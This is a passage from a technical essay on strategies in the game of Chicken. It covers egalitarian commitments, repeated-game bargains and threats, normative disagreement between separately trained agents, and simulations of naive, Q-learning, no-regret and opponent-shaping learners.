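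The egalitarian player could also do better against a greedy driver by swerving, for a payoff of −1. A player that maximises its opponent's payoff would do this. If designers can choose that objective, greed is no longer dominated, because a greedy player gets 1 against such an opponent and an egalitarian player gets only 1/c. The designers then face much the same problem as the drivers, because each would like to build the greedy agent if the other builds the yielding one.

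Levi and colleagues note that the greedy strategy is the best one against an opponent who always replies with a best response. So a player's choice should depend on which opponents it expects to meet. Suppose that a fraction q of them always go straight, while the rest see the player's x and reply to it. If x is at least 1/c and ties go the player's way, the opponents who reply will swerve, and the player's average payoff is

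x(1 − cq) − q.

If q is below 1/c, this is highest at x = 1, so the player should always go straight. If q is above 1/c, the player should choose the smallest x that still makes the others swerve, which is the egalitarian choice x = 1/c and yields 1/c − 2q. Always swerving instead yields −1, because every opponent then goes straight. A purely selfish player therefore does best with the egalitarian strategy when q is between 1/c and (1 + 1/c)/2.

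This range is 1% to 50.5% in full-stakes Chicken and about 33% to 67% in reduced-stakes Chicken. A player who would otherwise go straight should change its strategy on a slight suspicion that the opponent is committed when the crash penalty is 100, but only on a strong suspicion when the penalty is 3. It should swerve if more than about half of opponents are committed in the full-stakes game, or more than about two thirds in the reduced-stakes game.

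### The tie at the heart of the egalitarian strategy

The egalitarian calculation holds only if an indifferent opponent swerves, but that opponent has no selfish reason to do so. If it goes straight, the egalitarian player gets −2 + 1/c, which is −1.99 with full stakes and −1.67 with reduced stakes. The egalitarian player gets the same payoff against a greedy driver, but here the opponent has only chosen between two options with equal payoffs.

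Bulinski and colleagues study this weakness in general. They call a leader's best commitment "unstable" if the follower has another best response that is worse for the leader. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment is unique, and it is either a stable single action or an unstable mixture. As long as the follower's reply stays the same, the leader's payoff changes at a constant rate as the leader shifts probability from one action to another. A mixture can therefore be uniquely best only where the follower is indifferent between two or more replies.

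The theorem covers leaders who maximise their own payoff. The greedy strategy in Chicken fits the stable case, because a follower strictly prefers to swerve when the leader is certain to go straight. The theorem does not directly cover egalitarian leaders, but the egalitarian strategy in Chicken has the same weakness as the unstable mixtures.

A leader can protect itself by moving slightly away from the tie. If it goes straight with probability 1/c + e, its opponent expects ce less from going straight than from swerving. In full-stakes Chicken, the leader makes this difference 0.1 by going straight 1.1% of the time instead of 1%. In reduced-stakes Chicken, it must go straight 36.7% of the time instead of 33.3%. If both players add this margin, they lose less when the crash is more severe, with each player's expected payoff falling from −0.01 to about −0.012 with full stakes and from −0.33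 to about −0.40 with reduced stakes.

The margin slightly lowers the egalitarian player's payoff against a driver who is committed to going straight, from −1.99 to −2.09 with full stakes and from −1.67 to −1.73 with reduced stakes.

The opponent must also know the probability that the driver will go straight without knowing which action the driver will take. Conitzer points out that committing to a mixture differs from drawing an action at random and then committing to it, because in the second case the follower sees the result of the draw. If an egalitarian driver in full-stakes Chicken committed after the draw, the opponent would go straight in the 99 games out of 100 in which it saw that the driver would swerve, and the driver's average payoff would be −0.98. But if the opponent can observe only past actions, it will need hundreds of games to tell whether the driver goes straight 1% of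 the time or 0.5%, and the best response to 0.5% is to go straight. Programs that can read each other's strategies, but not each other's random numbers, would avoid both problems.

### Comparing payoffs between players

An egalitarian player maximises the payoff of whoever does worse, so it has to compare the two players' payoffs. Adding 1 to every payoff of player two in Table A changes none of the best responses, but it does change the egalitarian strategies. If player one goes straight with a probability x above 1/c and player two swerves, the payoffs are now x and 1 − x, and the lower of the two is highest at x = 1/2. An egalitarian player one therefore goes straight half the time instead of 1% of the time. An egalitarian player two now always swerves, because yielding to a driver who goes straight is worth 0 instead of −1. Both players get 0.5 in the new units, but their strategies are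 no longer in equilibrium, because player one would gain by always going straight.

Rescaling one player's payoffs can also change the egalitarian strategies. Doubling player two's payoffs has no effect in Table A, but in Table B it raises from 1/4 to 3/7 the probability that player one goes straight.

Levi and colleagues propose a normalisation to remove this dependence. They subtract each player's Stackelberg baseline from its payoff and divide by the size of its arrogance penalty. In Table A, player one's payoff becomes

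(R₁ − 1) / (1 + c).

On this scale, a player gets 0 when it leads successfully and −1 when both lead. Shifting or stretching a player's original payoffs no longer makes any difference. In symmetric games such as Tables A and B, the normalised egalitarian strategy is the same as the ordinary one. Levi and colleagues mention as a drawback that each player must first work out both players' Stackelberg strategies and the replies to them, which is hard to do while learning.

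Normalisation also affects whose losses count for more. If player two again has an armoured car and loses only 3 in a crash, while player one loses 100, the arrogance penalties are 4 for player two and 101 for player one. Yielding to an opponent who goes straight puts either player 2 units below its baseline, but on the normalised scale this is a loss of 0.5 for player two and only about 0.02 for player one. By the same case analysis as before, a normalised egalitarian player one always swerves, and player two goes straight about 92% of the time. Their payoffs in the original units are −0.92 and 0.92.

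With ordinary egalitarian welfare, the same two players would be in the mixed equilibrium, where player one's expected payoff is −0.01 and player two's is −0.33. The normalised version avoids crashes altogether by letting the better-protected player win almost every time. If the players were two countries and the armour was one country's system of shelters, few people would call this outcome egalitarian.

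### Games that need a different welfare function

Egalitarian welfare does not solve every non-coincidental game. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. They get 2 and 1 if both choose the first person's favourite, 1 and 2 if both choose the second's, and nothing if they go to different concerts. Greedy players each choose their own favourite and get 0. Egalitarian players have no way to choose between the concerts, because the worse-off player gets 1 at either.

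*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* makes this point more generally, for people who each deploy an agent to act for them. Even if they agree on a welfare function, several combinations of agents may maximise it, so they still have to agree on which one to deploy.

When Levi and colleagues apply the fairness function to Bach or Stravinsky, each person chooses their own favourite concert two thirds of the time and has an expected payoff of 0.667. This is better than always missing each other, but worse for both than going to either concert together, where even the less happy person gets 1. The function depends only on the gap between the payoffs, so using it can select an outcome that is worse for both people.

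Levi and colleagues constructed the Eagle Game to show that fairness can fail where egalitarian welfare succeeds. In this game, two players who maximise fairness get 0 each, two egalitarian players get 2 and 3, and two greedy players get −4 and −1. The researchers know of no welfare function that leads to a good equilibrium in every game, so they also designed a program that learns from experience which one to use.

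## Repeated play: threats, turn-taking and the egalitarian bargain

The strategies described so far are for a single game. Players who meet repeatedly can base each action on what the other did before, so they can reward swerving and punish going straight. This allows outcomes that are not equilibria of the single game, including both players always swerving.

### What threats can support

A threat can do only limited harm, because a player can guarantee itself some expected payoff whatever the opponent does. The highest expected payoff it can guarantee is its security level. In Table A, player one expects x(1 − cy) − y, which falls as y rises, so the opponent does the most harm by always going straight. Player one then expects −1 − (c − 1)x, which is highest at x = 0, so the security level is −1. In Table B it is 0. In both games, a player guarantees its security level by swerving.

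Under the folk theorem, security levels determine which outcomes threats can support. Andersen and Conitzer (2013), in *Fast Equilibrium Computation for Infinitely Repeated Games*, state the theorem for players who care about their average payoff over infinitely many rounds. A pair of average payoffs is feasible if some mixture of the game's outcomes produces it, and enforceable if each player gets at least its security level. Any pair that is both feasible and enforceable results from some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

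The proof constructs strategies in which both players follow a sequence of actions that produces the chosen averages. If one player departs from the sequence, the other switches permanently to the strategy that holds the deviator to its security level. A one-off gain makes no difference to an infinite average, so the deviator cannot raise its average by departing.

In Table A, the supportable payoff pairs form a triangle with corners at (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Every way of dividing the wins without crashing lies on the edge between the first two corners, with mutual swerving at its midpoint. The triangle is the same however severe the crash is, as long as c is above 1.

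At the third corner, each player gets only its security level. For example, both could crash in one game out of every c and swerve in the rest, which means crashing in 1% of full-stakes games or a third of reduced-stakes games. Each player would keep to this pattern because the other would punish any change. The folk theorem therefore does not guarantee that patient players will do well.

### Two threats that keep both players swerving

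Most players care about when they receive their payoffs. Suppose a payoff in the next game is worth d times as much as the same payoff now, where d, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. We can also treat d as the probability that each game is followed by another, in which case the players expect d/(1 − d) games after the current one.

Suppose both players swerve until one of them goes straight. From then on, the deviator must swerve in every game while the other goes straight. The deviator gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in each later game, so deviating does not pay if

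d/(1 − d) ≥ 1, which means d ≥ 1/2.

The crash cost does not appear because nobody crashes, even during the punishment. Both players also have reason to carry out the punishment, since it repeats a pure equilibrium of the one-shot game.

Alternatively, both players could respond to a deviation by playing the mixed equilibrium in every later game. Each would then expect −1/c per game, so deviating does not pay if

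(1/c) × d/(1 − d) ≥ 1, which means d ≥ c/(c + 1).

| Response to a deviation | Lowest d, full stakes | Lowest d, reduced stakes |
|---|---|---|
| The deviator swerves alone | 0.5 (1 further game expected) | 0.5 (1 further game expected) |
| Both play the mixed equilibrium | 0.99 (100 further games) | 0.75 (3 further games) |

A less severe crash strengthens the second threat because it lowers payoffs in the mixed equilibrium. Returning to that equilibrium reduces each player's payoff by only 0.01 per game with full stakes, but by 0.33 with reduced stakes. The lower payoffs hurt players in a single game but help them keep a bargain in the repeated one. Players need the least patience at c = 1, where d must be at least 1/2. When c is below 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma and the natural punishment is for both to go straight. The required d then rises again, reaching 2/3 at c = 0.5.

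The first threat requires less patience, but the players must agree on who deviated. If each believes that the other did, both go straight and crash in every game. Since the punisher gets a payoff of 1 per game, each player also has a motive to accuse the other. The second threat treats the players alike, so they need only notice that something went wrong.

Punishments need not last forever. Andersen and Conitzer point out that a punishment only has to be harsh enough to make the deviator regret deviating. Likewise, it only has to last long enough to do so. In Table A, making the deviator swerve alone for two games is enough if d is at least 0.62, and three games are enough if d is at least 0.55. One game is never enough, because the deviator only loses later what it has already won. If the punishment is the mixed equilibrium instead, it must last more than c games, which is over 100 with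 full stakes.

Mutual swerving is easier to support in Table B. A deviator gains 10 and then loses 30 in each later game where it swerves alone. Permanent punishment deters this if d is at least 1/4, and a single game of punishment is enough if d is at least 1/3.

Players can also take turns going straight, as some pairs of people do in experiments. This requires no threat, because the players are at a pure equilibrium in every game. But the first to go straight has an advantage if payoffs lose value with time. In Table A, that player's discounted total is 1/(1 + d) and the other's is −1/(1 + d). With d = 0.9 these are about 0.53 and −0.53, so each player still prefers to be the one who goes straight in the first game.

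### Finding the egalitarian point

*A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) uses the folk theorem to find equilibria of repeated games efficiently. Its algorithm produces strategies that a finite-state machine can follow. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote and Littman) extends the algorithm to games in which each round consists of several moves.

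Their algorithm looks for the egalitarian point, the feasible pair of payoffs that maximises the smaller of the two players' gains over their security levels. If the security levels are v₁ and v₂, this is the pair that maximises

min(R₁ − v₁, R₂ − v₂).

The one-shot egalitarian strategy also favours whichever player does worse, but each player using it chooses alone and assumes the other will reply selfishly. In repeated play, the algorithm plans for both players and adds threats to keep them to the plan.

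For Table A, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Subtract the security level of −1 from every payoff. Mutual swerving is now worth 1 to each player, and a lone straight driver gets 2 while the swerver gets 0.
2. Find the best outcome for each player, which gives (2, 0) and (0, 2). Neither is equal, so the egalitarian point must lie between them or further out.
3. Find weights that make these two outcomes equally good. By symmetry, each player's gain gets a weight of one half, and both outcomes score 1.
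4. Look for an outcome with a higher score. There is none, since mutual swerving also scores 1, so the search stops.
5. Mix the two outcomes so that the players gain equally. Each player goes straight in half the games, and each gains 1 on average.

A gain of 1 over a security level of −1 is a payoff of 0. The algorithm would choose turn-taking here, but mutual swerving gives the same average payoffs. Each player gets 0 for any c above 1, compared with −1/c at the mixed equilibrium of the single game. If players reach this bargain, making the crash less severe does not lower their payoffs as long as c stays above 1.

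The fourth step matters in Table B. Taking turns scores 20 and mutual swerving scores 30, so the egalitarian point is 30 each, and only mutual swerving achieves it.

Munoz de Cote and Littman tested the algorithm on a grid game with some of the structure of Chicken. Each of two players wants to take a central path to a goal worth 100, but does better on a side path if the other takes the centre. Each step lowers a player's payoff by 1, and the side path leads through a barrier that stops a player half the time. An algorithm that computes correlated equilibria at each position sent one player through the centre and the other round the side, for payoffs of 88.3 and 43.7. The second player got no more than its security level.

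The egalitarian algorithm gave both players 83.6. One player goes through the centre and waits beside the goal until the other catches up, and they swap roles each round. Compared with the other solution, the favoured player loses 4.7 and its opponent gains 39.9. However, the game has no special penalty for collisions, and one program computed both players' strategies, so the result shows that a fair bargain can be efficient but not that two independent agents would find it.

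### Bully and Godfather

*Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) studies two strategies, "Bully" and "Godfather", for an agent that expects its opponent to learn.

Bully plays its Stackelberg strategy, limited to a single action, in every game. In Chicken it therefore always goes straight.

Godfather first picks a pair of actions that gives both players more than their security levels, and plays its own part. If the opponent plays its part too, Godfather plays its part again in the next game. Otherwise, Godfather plays whatever holds the opponent to its security level, even if this greatly lowers its own payoff. In Chicken, the pair is mutual swerving and the punishment is going straight. Godfather therefore starts by swerving and then copies the opponent's previous action, like tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

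Littman and Stone tested both strategies against Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. One learner had no memory of earlier games, while the other remembered its own last action. In their version of Chicken, T = 3.5, R = 3, S = 1.5 and P = 1. They did 100 runs of 30,000 games each and averaged the payoffs from the last 5,000 games of every run.

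Bully got about 3.37 against either learner, a little below 3.5, as one would expect given the learners' random exploratory actions. Godfather got 2.95 against the learner with memory, close to the 3 available from mutual swerving, and 2.85 against the learner without memory. Littman and Stone found the second result surprising because that learner could not connect the punishment with its own earlier action. Their preliminary explanation is that the learner swerved for a while, tried going straight, was punished and returned to swerving, in a cycle of a few dozen games.

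Bully does better than Godfather against learners, but two Bullies crash in every game, while two Godfathers always swerve. Littman and Stone argued this from the definitions and did not report experiments with such pairs. By the same reasoning, when Bully plays Godfather, Bully wins the first game, Godfather goes straight in the second as a punishment, and they crash from then on because Bully never changes and Godfather never stops punishing.

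In Table A, the long-run average payoffs for the player using each strategy are therefore:

| | Against a learner that yields to Bully and cooperates with Godfather | Against Bully | Against Godfather |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bully** | 1 | −c | −c |
| **Godfather** | 0 | −c | 0 |

Bully gains 1 relative to Godfather when it meets a learner and loses c when it meets a Godfather, so it is the better choice only if learners outnumber Godfathers by more than c to one. This threshold is 100 to one with full stakes but three to one with reduced stakes, so a less damaging crash makes Bully the better choice in many more populations.

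A related theorem explains when bullying should succeed. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* describes a patient player who faces a series of short-run opponents. If the patient player always takes the Stackelberg action, the opponents come to expect it and respond accordingly, so the patient player's payoff approaches the Stackelberg payoff. But when both players expect a long relationship, each can hope that the other will adapt. Littman and Stone note that players may even gain by appearing stupid, because there is no point in threatening a player who seems unable to learn from threats. Two clever players may each delay learning in the hope that the other will give in first.

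Godfather's punishment lasts only one game, which is too short to deter an impatient opponent in Table A. An opponent that alternates between going straight and swerving gets 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. This averages 0, the same as mutual swerving, but is worth more than mutual swerving if earlier payoffs count for more. In Littman and Stone's version of the game, alternating would average 2.5 instead of the 3 from mutual swerving, so the threat deters patient players.

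### When players back different bargains

Threats can sustain almost any division of the wins, so two players can each be ready to enforce a different one. Munoz de Cote and Littman acknowledge that the folk theorem may leave infinitely many payoffs to choose from. The egalitarian point solves this problem only if both players adopt it.

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) examine what happens when people separately train agents on different ideas of a fair bargain. They call this "normative disagreement" and represent each idea by a welfare function. They consider symmetric games easier because, if the players can use a shared coin toss, every welfare function that treats them alike recommends the same fair lottery over the efficient outcomes.

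This helps in Table A, but agents with the same welfare function could still carry out the bargain differently, because mutual swerving and turn-taking both give each player 0. Suppose one agent takes turns and the other expects mutual swerving. If the second punishes any deviation by going straight forever, they crash whenever the first takes its turn to go straight. If the second is a Godfather, they never crash, because Godfather goes straight in exactly the games where the other agent yields. A short punishment is a weaker deterrent, but it handles this kind of misunderstanding better.

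Disagreement is harder to avoid when the players have different interests at stake. Suppose that player two really does care twice as much about every outcome in Table A, and that both players accept this comparison. Player two's security level is then −2. Three common welfare functions now recommend three different bargains:

| What the welfare function maximises | Share of games won by player one | Share won by player two |
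|---|---|---|
| Total payoff (utilitarian) | 0 | 1 |
| Product of the gains over security levels (Nash) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Smaller gain over security levels (egalitarian) | 2/3 | 1/3 |

If player one follows the egalitarian bargain and player two the Nash bargain by taking turns, player one goes straight in two thirds of the games and player two in half. They must therefore crash in at least one game in six, even before either punishes the other. Once punishment starts, each goes straight in response to what it sees as a violation, and they crash in every game. Stastny and colleagues prove more generally that, in a class of asymmetric repeated games, agents with different welfare functions can have strategies that are optimal by their own standards yet lead to mutual punishment, in which neither gets more than its security level.

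Stastny and colleagues did not include Chicken in their experiments, but one of their games combined a temptation to defect with a dispute over fairness. Two players collect coins on a grid. They can take some coins only by acting together, and doing so maximises the total payoff but benefits one player more. Other coins go to a single player. If an agent's welfare function penalises inequality, its preferred plan therefore gives some of these to the less favoured player. Each agent learned a plan that maximised its welfare function and punished departures from that plan. The researchers scored pairs of agents on a scale where 0 is a breakdown of cooperation and 1 is the best result by at least one of the welfare functions.

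Separately trained agents scored 0.82 when both maximised the total payoff and 0.95 when both had an inequality-averse objective. When their objectives differed, they scored 0.12 in one assignment of roles and 0.92 in the other. Perhaps each agent demanded the bargain that favoured it in the 0.12 case, and conceded more than the other demanded in the 0.92 case. Threats of punishment were meant to protect cooperation, but the agents sometimes mistook an attempt at a fairer division for defection, and punishing it helped to break cooperation down.

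Stastny and colleagues propose agents that accept several welfare functions. Such an agent checks whether its opponent is following another function on its list. If so, it chooses again from the list, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions there. Replacing one agent in the worst pair with a flexible one raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent they replaced. In a simpler game, a repeated, asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, cooperation failed only when the two agents' lists shared no welfare function.

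However, a stubborn opponent can exploit a flexible agent by refusing every bargain except its own favourite. The people who deploy the agents then face the same problem as designers who choose between greedy and yielding agents. Flexibility can still be worthwhile, just as it is worth swerving when the other driver will not, but the conflict over who should concede remains.

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* suggests that agents might reach an efficient bargain without sharing a norm. It argues informally, using a toy model, that a particular type of learner would usually find an efficient outcome in a repeated two-player game, even if the players started with different beliefs. These learners allow for worst cases within each hypothesis about the opponent, but act on the most favourable hypothesis that experience has not yet ruled out. In Chicken, that hypothesis is that the opponent will yield,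 and two agents that both act on it crash. If they took ten games to abandon it, each would lose 1,000 with full stakes and 30 with reduced stakes.

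## Simulations with agents that ignore each other's learning

Threats and bargains only work on players who expect the opponent to react to what they do. A naive learner ignores such reactions because it treats the opponent's strategy as fixed. Researchers often use naive learners as a baseline for programs that try to influence each other's learning. The behaviour of naive learners in Table A is simple enough to work out by hand.

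### Two naive learners

Suppose both players follow the naive rule with the same step size δ:

new x = x + δ(1 − cy)

new y = y + δ(1 − cx).

Subtracting the second line from the first shows what happens to the difference between the players:

new (x − y) = (1 + δc)(x − y).

Adding the two lines shows what happens to the sum, which is 2/c at the mixed equilibrium:

new (x + y − 2/c) = (1 − δc)(x + y − 2/c).

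In each round the difference grows by the proportion δc, while the sum's distance from its equilibrium value shrinks by the same proportion, as long as δ is below 1/c. The mixed equilibrium is a saddle, meaning that the learners approach it in one direction and move away from it in another. They reach it only if they start with the same probability of going straight. Otherwise, the player who starts with the higher probability ends up always going straight, and the other always swerving. Hutter describes the same outcome for naive learners in Chicken, where small differences in the starting parameters decide who goes straight and who swerves.

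Differences in learning speed can also decide which player swerves. If both players start with a one-half probability of going straight and player two takes larger steps, both probabilities fall at first, but player two's falls faster, so player two ends up swerving. The faster learner wins only if both probabilities start below 1/c. In full-stakes Chicken this threshold is 1%, so the faster learner nearly always loses.

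### Two runs from the same start

The two runs below are calculated from Table A, not taken from a published experiment. Both start with player one going straight 51% of the time and player two 49%, and use a step size of 0.005. In the first step at full stakes, player one's slope is 1 − 100 × 0.49 = −48, so x falls by 0.24. Player two's slope is −50, so y falls by 0.25.

| Steps taken | Full stakes: x, y | Reduced stakes: x, y |
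|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.510, 0.490 | 0.510, 0.490 |
| 1 | 0.270, 0.240 | 0.508, 0.487 |
| 2 | 0.155, 0.110 | 0.505, 0.485 |
| 3 | 0.105, 0.038 | 0.503, 0.482 |
| 4 | 0.091, 0 | 0.501, 0.480 |
| 100 | 0.571, 0 | 0.414, 0.326 |
| 200 | 1, 0 | 0.538, 0.145 |
| 237 | 1, 0 | 0.679, 0 |
| 302 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Player two stops going straight after 4 steps at full stakes and after 237 at reduced stakes, mainly because the difference between the players grows by 50% per step at full stakes and by 1.5% at reduced stakes. Player two's probability of going straight also has less far to fall at full stakes, where the mixed equilibrium is 1% instead of 33%.

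Crashes do more total damage at reduced stakes, even though each one is milder, because the learners take much longer to settle who will yield. At full stakes, the players can expect 0.34 crashes over the whole run and lose about 34 each in payoff. At reduced stakes, they can expect about 31 crashes and lose about 92 each.

This depends on using the same step size in both games. A programmer might instead divide all payoffs by c before training, so that δc is the same at either level of stakes. With δc at 0.5 in both games, player two gives up after 9 steps at reduced stakes, which is still later than at full stakes, but each player now loses only about 3.4 from the crashes. The more harmful crash ends the standoff sooner under either choice of step size, but whether it also reduces the players' losses depends on that choice.

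The calculation is also simplified by letting each learner know the other's exact probability and respond to expected payoffs. Most learning programs instead have to estimate the slope from the results of individual games, and chance differences in those estimates would separate even two learners that started out identical. The learners here also have no memory of earlier games, so they cannot take turns.

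Player two loses every later game because it started two percentage points behind. If it had gone straight slightly more often at the start, it would have won them all. It cannot learn this because its slope measures only the gain against an opponent that doesn't change. Runs like these show where a simple learning rule leads, but they don't predict how agents that model one another will behave, since such an agent might deliberately keep going straight.

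### Populations of hawks and doves

Biologists usually model adaptation in a population instead of a single learner. In the standard model, known as replicator dynamics, each type grows or shrinks according to how its payoff compares with the average. If a share p of a single population always goes straight in Table A, that share changes at the rate

p(1 − p)(1 − cp).

This moves the population towards the stable share of 1/c described earlier. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a hawk-dove example with a prize of 2, in which two hawks get −1 each and two doves get 1 each. This is Table A with c = 2 and 1 added to every payoff, so half the population are hawks at the stable point.

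The mixture is also evolutionarily stable, which means that a rare mutant strategy cannot spread. A mutant that goes straight with some other probability x does just as well against the mixture as the mixture does against itself. But the mixture does better against the mutant than the mutant does against its own kind, by

c(x − 1/c)²,

which is always positive. The penalty for departing from the mixture by a given amount is therefore 33 times larger at full stakes than at reduced stakes.

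The mixture is unstable if territory owners only meet intruders. The share of hawks among the owners, x, then changes at the rate x(1 − x)(1 − cy), and the share among the intruders, y, at the rate y(1 − y)(1 − cx). Near the mixed equilibrium, the difference between the groups grows at the rate 1 − 1/c, which is 0.99 with full stakes and 0.67 with reduced stakes. Raising the crash cost from 3 to 100 speeds up the separation by only about half, compared with a factor of 33 for naive learners with a fixed step size. The increase is smaller because hawks are rare when the crash cost is high, and the share of a rare type changes more slowly. The large gap between the two runs in the table is therefore partly due to the naive rule.

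### Q-learning

Q-learners learn the payoffs by trial and error. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) points out that Q-learning would converge on the best response to fixed opponents, but is not guaranteed to converge when all the players are learning. Simulations are therefore the main source of evidence about pairs of Q-learners.

Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, trained two agents to cross a 64-by-64 grid. Each agent got a reward for reaching the opposite side, a large penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every time step. In one version the agents started face to face, and in the other their paths crossed at right angles. Both versions were symmetric, yet one agent always learned to go straight and the other to step aside or wait. The agent that went straight was the one that happened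 to find the reward first.

This matches the saddle, in which a small early lead decides the roles. But Reddi and Vinnicombe do not report the number of runs or the crash rate, so it is hard to tell how reliably the agents separate or how often they collide first. Their payoff table also gives an agent that swerves the same reward whether or not the other swerves, which makes yielding easier than in standard Chicken, where swerving alone is worse than swerving together.

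In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) had each pair of agents play 50,000 games with the payoffs of Table A and c = 10. No people took part. Some of the Q-learners maximised their average payoff. Others followed prospect theory, a model of human decisions in which a loss counts for more than an equal gain, here 2.25 times as much. The researchers compared three ways of setting the reference point that separates gains from losses.

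When agents had no memory of earlier games, most pairs settled on one player going straight and the other swerving. In a few unstable pairs, one player swerved about 95% of the time and the other about half the time. If their choices were independent, they would have crashed in about 2.5% of games, compared with 1% at the mixed equilibrium. Agents that dislike losses did better than the ordinary learners under two of the three reference points, although one might expect them to be the ones that yield.

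When the agents could remember the last two games, some pairs still settled into fixed roles, but in others both players swerved about 80% or 60% of the time. If the players chose independently at these rates, they would crash in 4% or 16% of games, which would lower each player's average payoff by 0.4 or 1.6. Waldner and colleagues do not report crash rates, but under two of the three reference points the learners' average payoffs approached 0. Only crashes lower the players' combined payoff in Table A, so crashes must have been rare in those runs. The agents had probably learned to use their memory of past games to avoid going straight at the same time, as players who take turns do. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) notes more generally that what a learner can observe and remember shapes how it ends up behaving.

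Larger groups of Q-learners can also sort themselves into roles. In *Emergence of anti-coordinated patterns in snowdrift game by reinforcement learning* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 10,000 agents on a grid each played against their nearest neighbours. The payoffs were T = 1 + b, R = 1, S = 1 − b and P = 0, with b between 0 and 1. Subtracting 1 from each payoff and dividing by b gives Table A with c = 1/b, so raising b makes the crash milder relative to the other payoffs. Each agent remembered its own last action and how many of its neighbours had swerved.

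Where agents had four neighbours, large regions settled into a chequerboard in which every agent did the opposite of its neighbours. Agents inside these regions crashed only because 1% of moves were random. As b rose and crashes became milder, the share of agents who swerved fell overall, but it stayed almost flat over some ranges because the chequerboard held.

Where agents had six neighbours, the grid consisted of triangles, and three agents in a triangle cannot all do the opposite of each other. With a relatively severe crash, the third agent swerved, leaving one straight driver per triangle and no crashes. With a milder crash, the third agent went straight and a third of neighbouring pairs crashed, still far fewer than the 81% expected at the mixed equilibrium when b = 0.9. Ding and colleagues note that such patterns are surprisingly rare in older models where agents imitate each other.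 Imitation makes neighbours more alike, even though Chicken rewards them for acting differently.

### No-regret learning

A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every game, if the opponent's actions had stayed the same. Suppose an opponent in reduced-stakes Chicken went straight in 20 games out of 100. Always going straight would have earned 80 − 60 = 20, and always swerving would have earned −20. A player who earned 5 therefore has a regret of 15, or 0.15 per game. A no-regret algorithm has an average regret per game that falls towards zero as play continues, whatever the opponent does. The naive rule is a no-regret algorithm if its step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

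If both players use no-regret algorithms in Chicken, the record of their play approaches a correlated equilibrium, as with regret matching. Suppose a mediator picks a past game at random and tells each player to repeat their move from it. If player one could gain by going straight whenever the mediator says to swerve, then player one would also have gained by going straight in the past games where they swerved, and would have a large regret. Low regret therefore means that neither player has much to gain from disobeying the mediator.

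In games with more actions, this argument needs a stricter condition called no swap regret, which means that a player could not have gained by replacing one action with another every time they played it. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) treats the two conditions separately. In Chicken they are equivalent, because a player who replaces every swerve with going straight always goes straight.

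The guarantee limits how often no-regret learners can crash in the long run. In a correlated equilibrium of Table A, a player told to go straight must believe that the other will do so with a probability of at most 1/c. Each player must therefore win at least c − 1 games for every crash. Out of every 2c − 1 games, at most one can then be a crash, which gives a maximum crash rate of

1 / (2c − 1).

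This is about 0.5% with full stakes and 20% with reduced stakes. At these rates, each player would lose an average of 0.50 per game with full stakes and 0.60 with reduced stakes. The limit on the players' losses is almost the same in both games, although a crash does 33 times as much harm with full stakes.

Within this limit, low regret does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026), in *Phi-Actor-Critic*, call this the "selection gap" and propose a training method that maximises the total payoff while keeping each agent's regret low. The method trains the agents together, using a shared program to evaluate all their actions. This could suit one company's fleet of vehicles, but not two rivals that train their agents separately. Maximising the total payoff in Table A would also not determine who wins.

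### A committed player against a learner

The guarantee that protects a no-regret learner also makes it easy to exploit. Brown and colleagues explain that a player who commits to its Stackelberg strategy against any no-regret learner can get an average payoff that approaches its Stackelberg payoff, with some complications when the learner is indifferent between actions. The learner eventually plays its best response, as a follower would, even though the player never announces its commitment.

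In Chicken, the committed player always goes straight. The learner gets −1 when it swerves and −c when it goes straight, so each game in which it goes straight adds c − 1 to its regret relative to always swerving. To keep its average regret near zero, it must almost always swerve. The committed player's average payoff therefore approaches 1 and the learner's approaches −1. With the step size used in the two runs above, a naive learner that starts with a one-half probability of going straight stops doing so after 2 games at full stakes and after 50 at reduced stakes.

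Brown and colleagues then ask whether two players would both choose no-swap-regret algorithms. In games that meet a mild condition, as Chicken does, a pair of these algorithms can be stable only if a single correlated equilibrium gives both players their Stackelberg payoffs. In Table A, each Stackelberg payoff is 1 and the players' payoffs never sum to more than 0, so no pair is stable. At least one of the two learners must average 0 or less per game, and could average about 1 instead by committing to go straight while the other keeps learning.

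Waldner and colleagues included an agent that makes this commitment and, like Bully, always goes straight in Chicken. It had a clear advantage over the learners, which had to adapt to it. When two of these agents met, they crashed in every game and lost 10 each time.

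## Simulations with agents that try to steer each other's learning

Unlike the learners described so far, which only adapt to each other, an opponent-shaping agent tries to influence how its opponent adapts. It works out how its own strategy will affect what the opponent learns next, and chooses its strategy partly for that effect. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the first such method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in 2018.

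LOLA became known for its results in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) tested it in a version where each player gets −1 if both keep silent and −2 if both confess. Two naive learners averaged −1.98, and two LOLA learners averaged −1.09. In that game, a player can encourage the opponent to keep silent by rewarding silence, as tit-for-tat does. In Chicken, a player gains by getting the opponent to swerve, and the simplest way is to go straight.

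### The extra term in LOLA's update

Suppose player one in Table A is a LOLA learner. It assumes that player two is a naive learner, who will next change y by

η(1 − cx),

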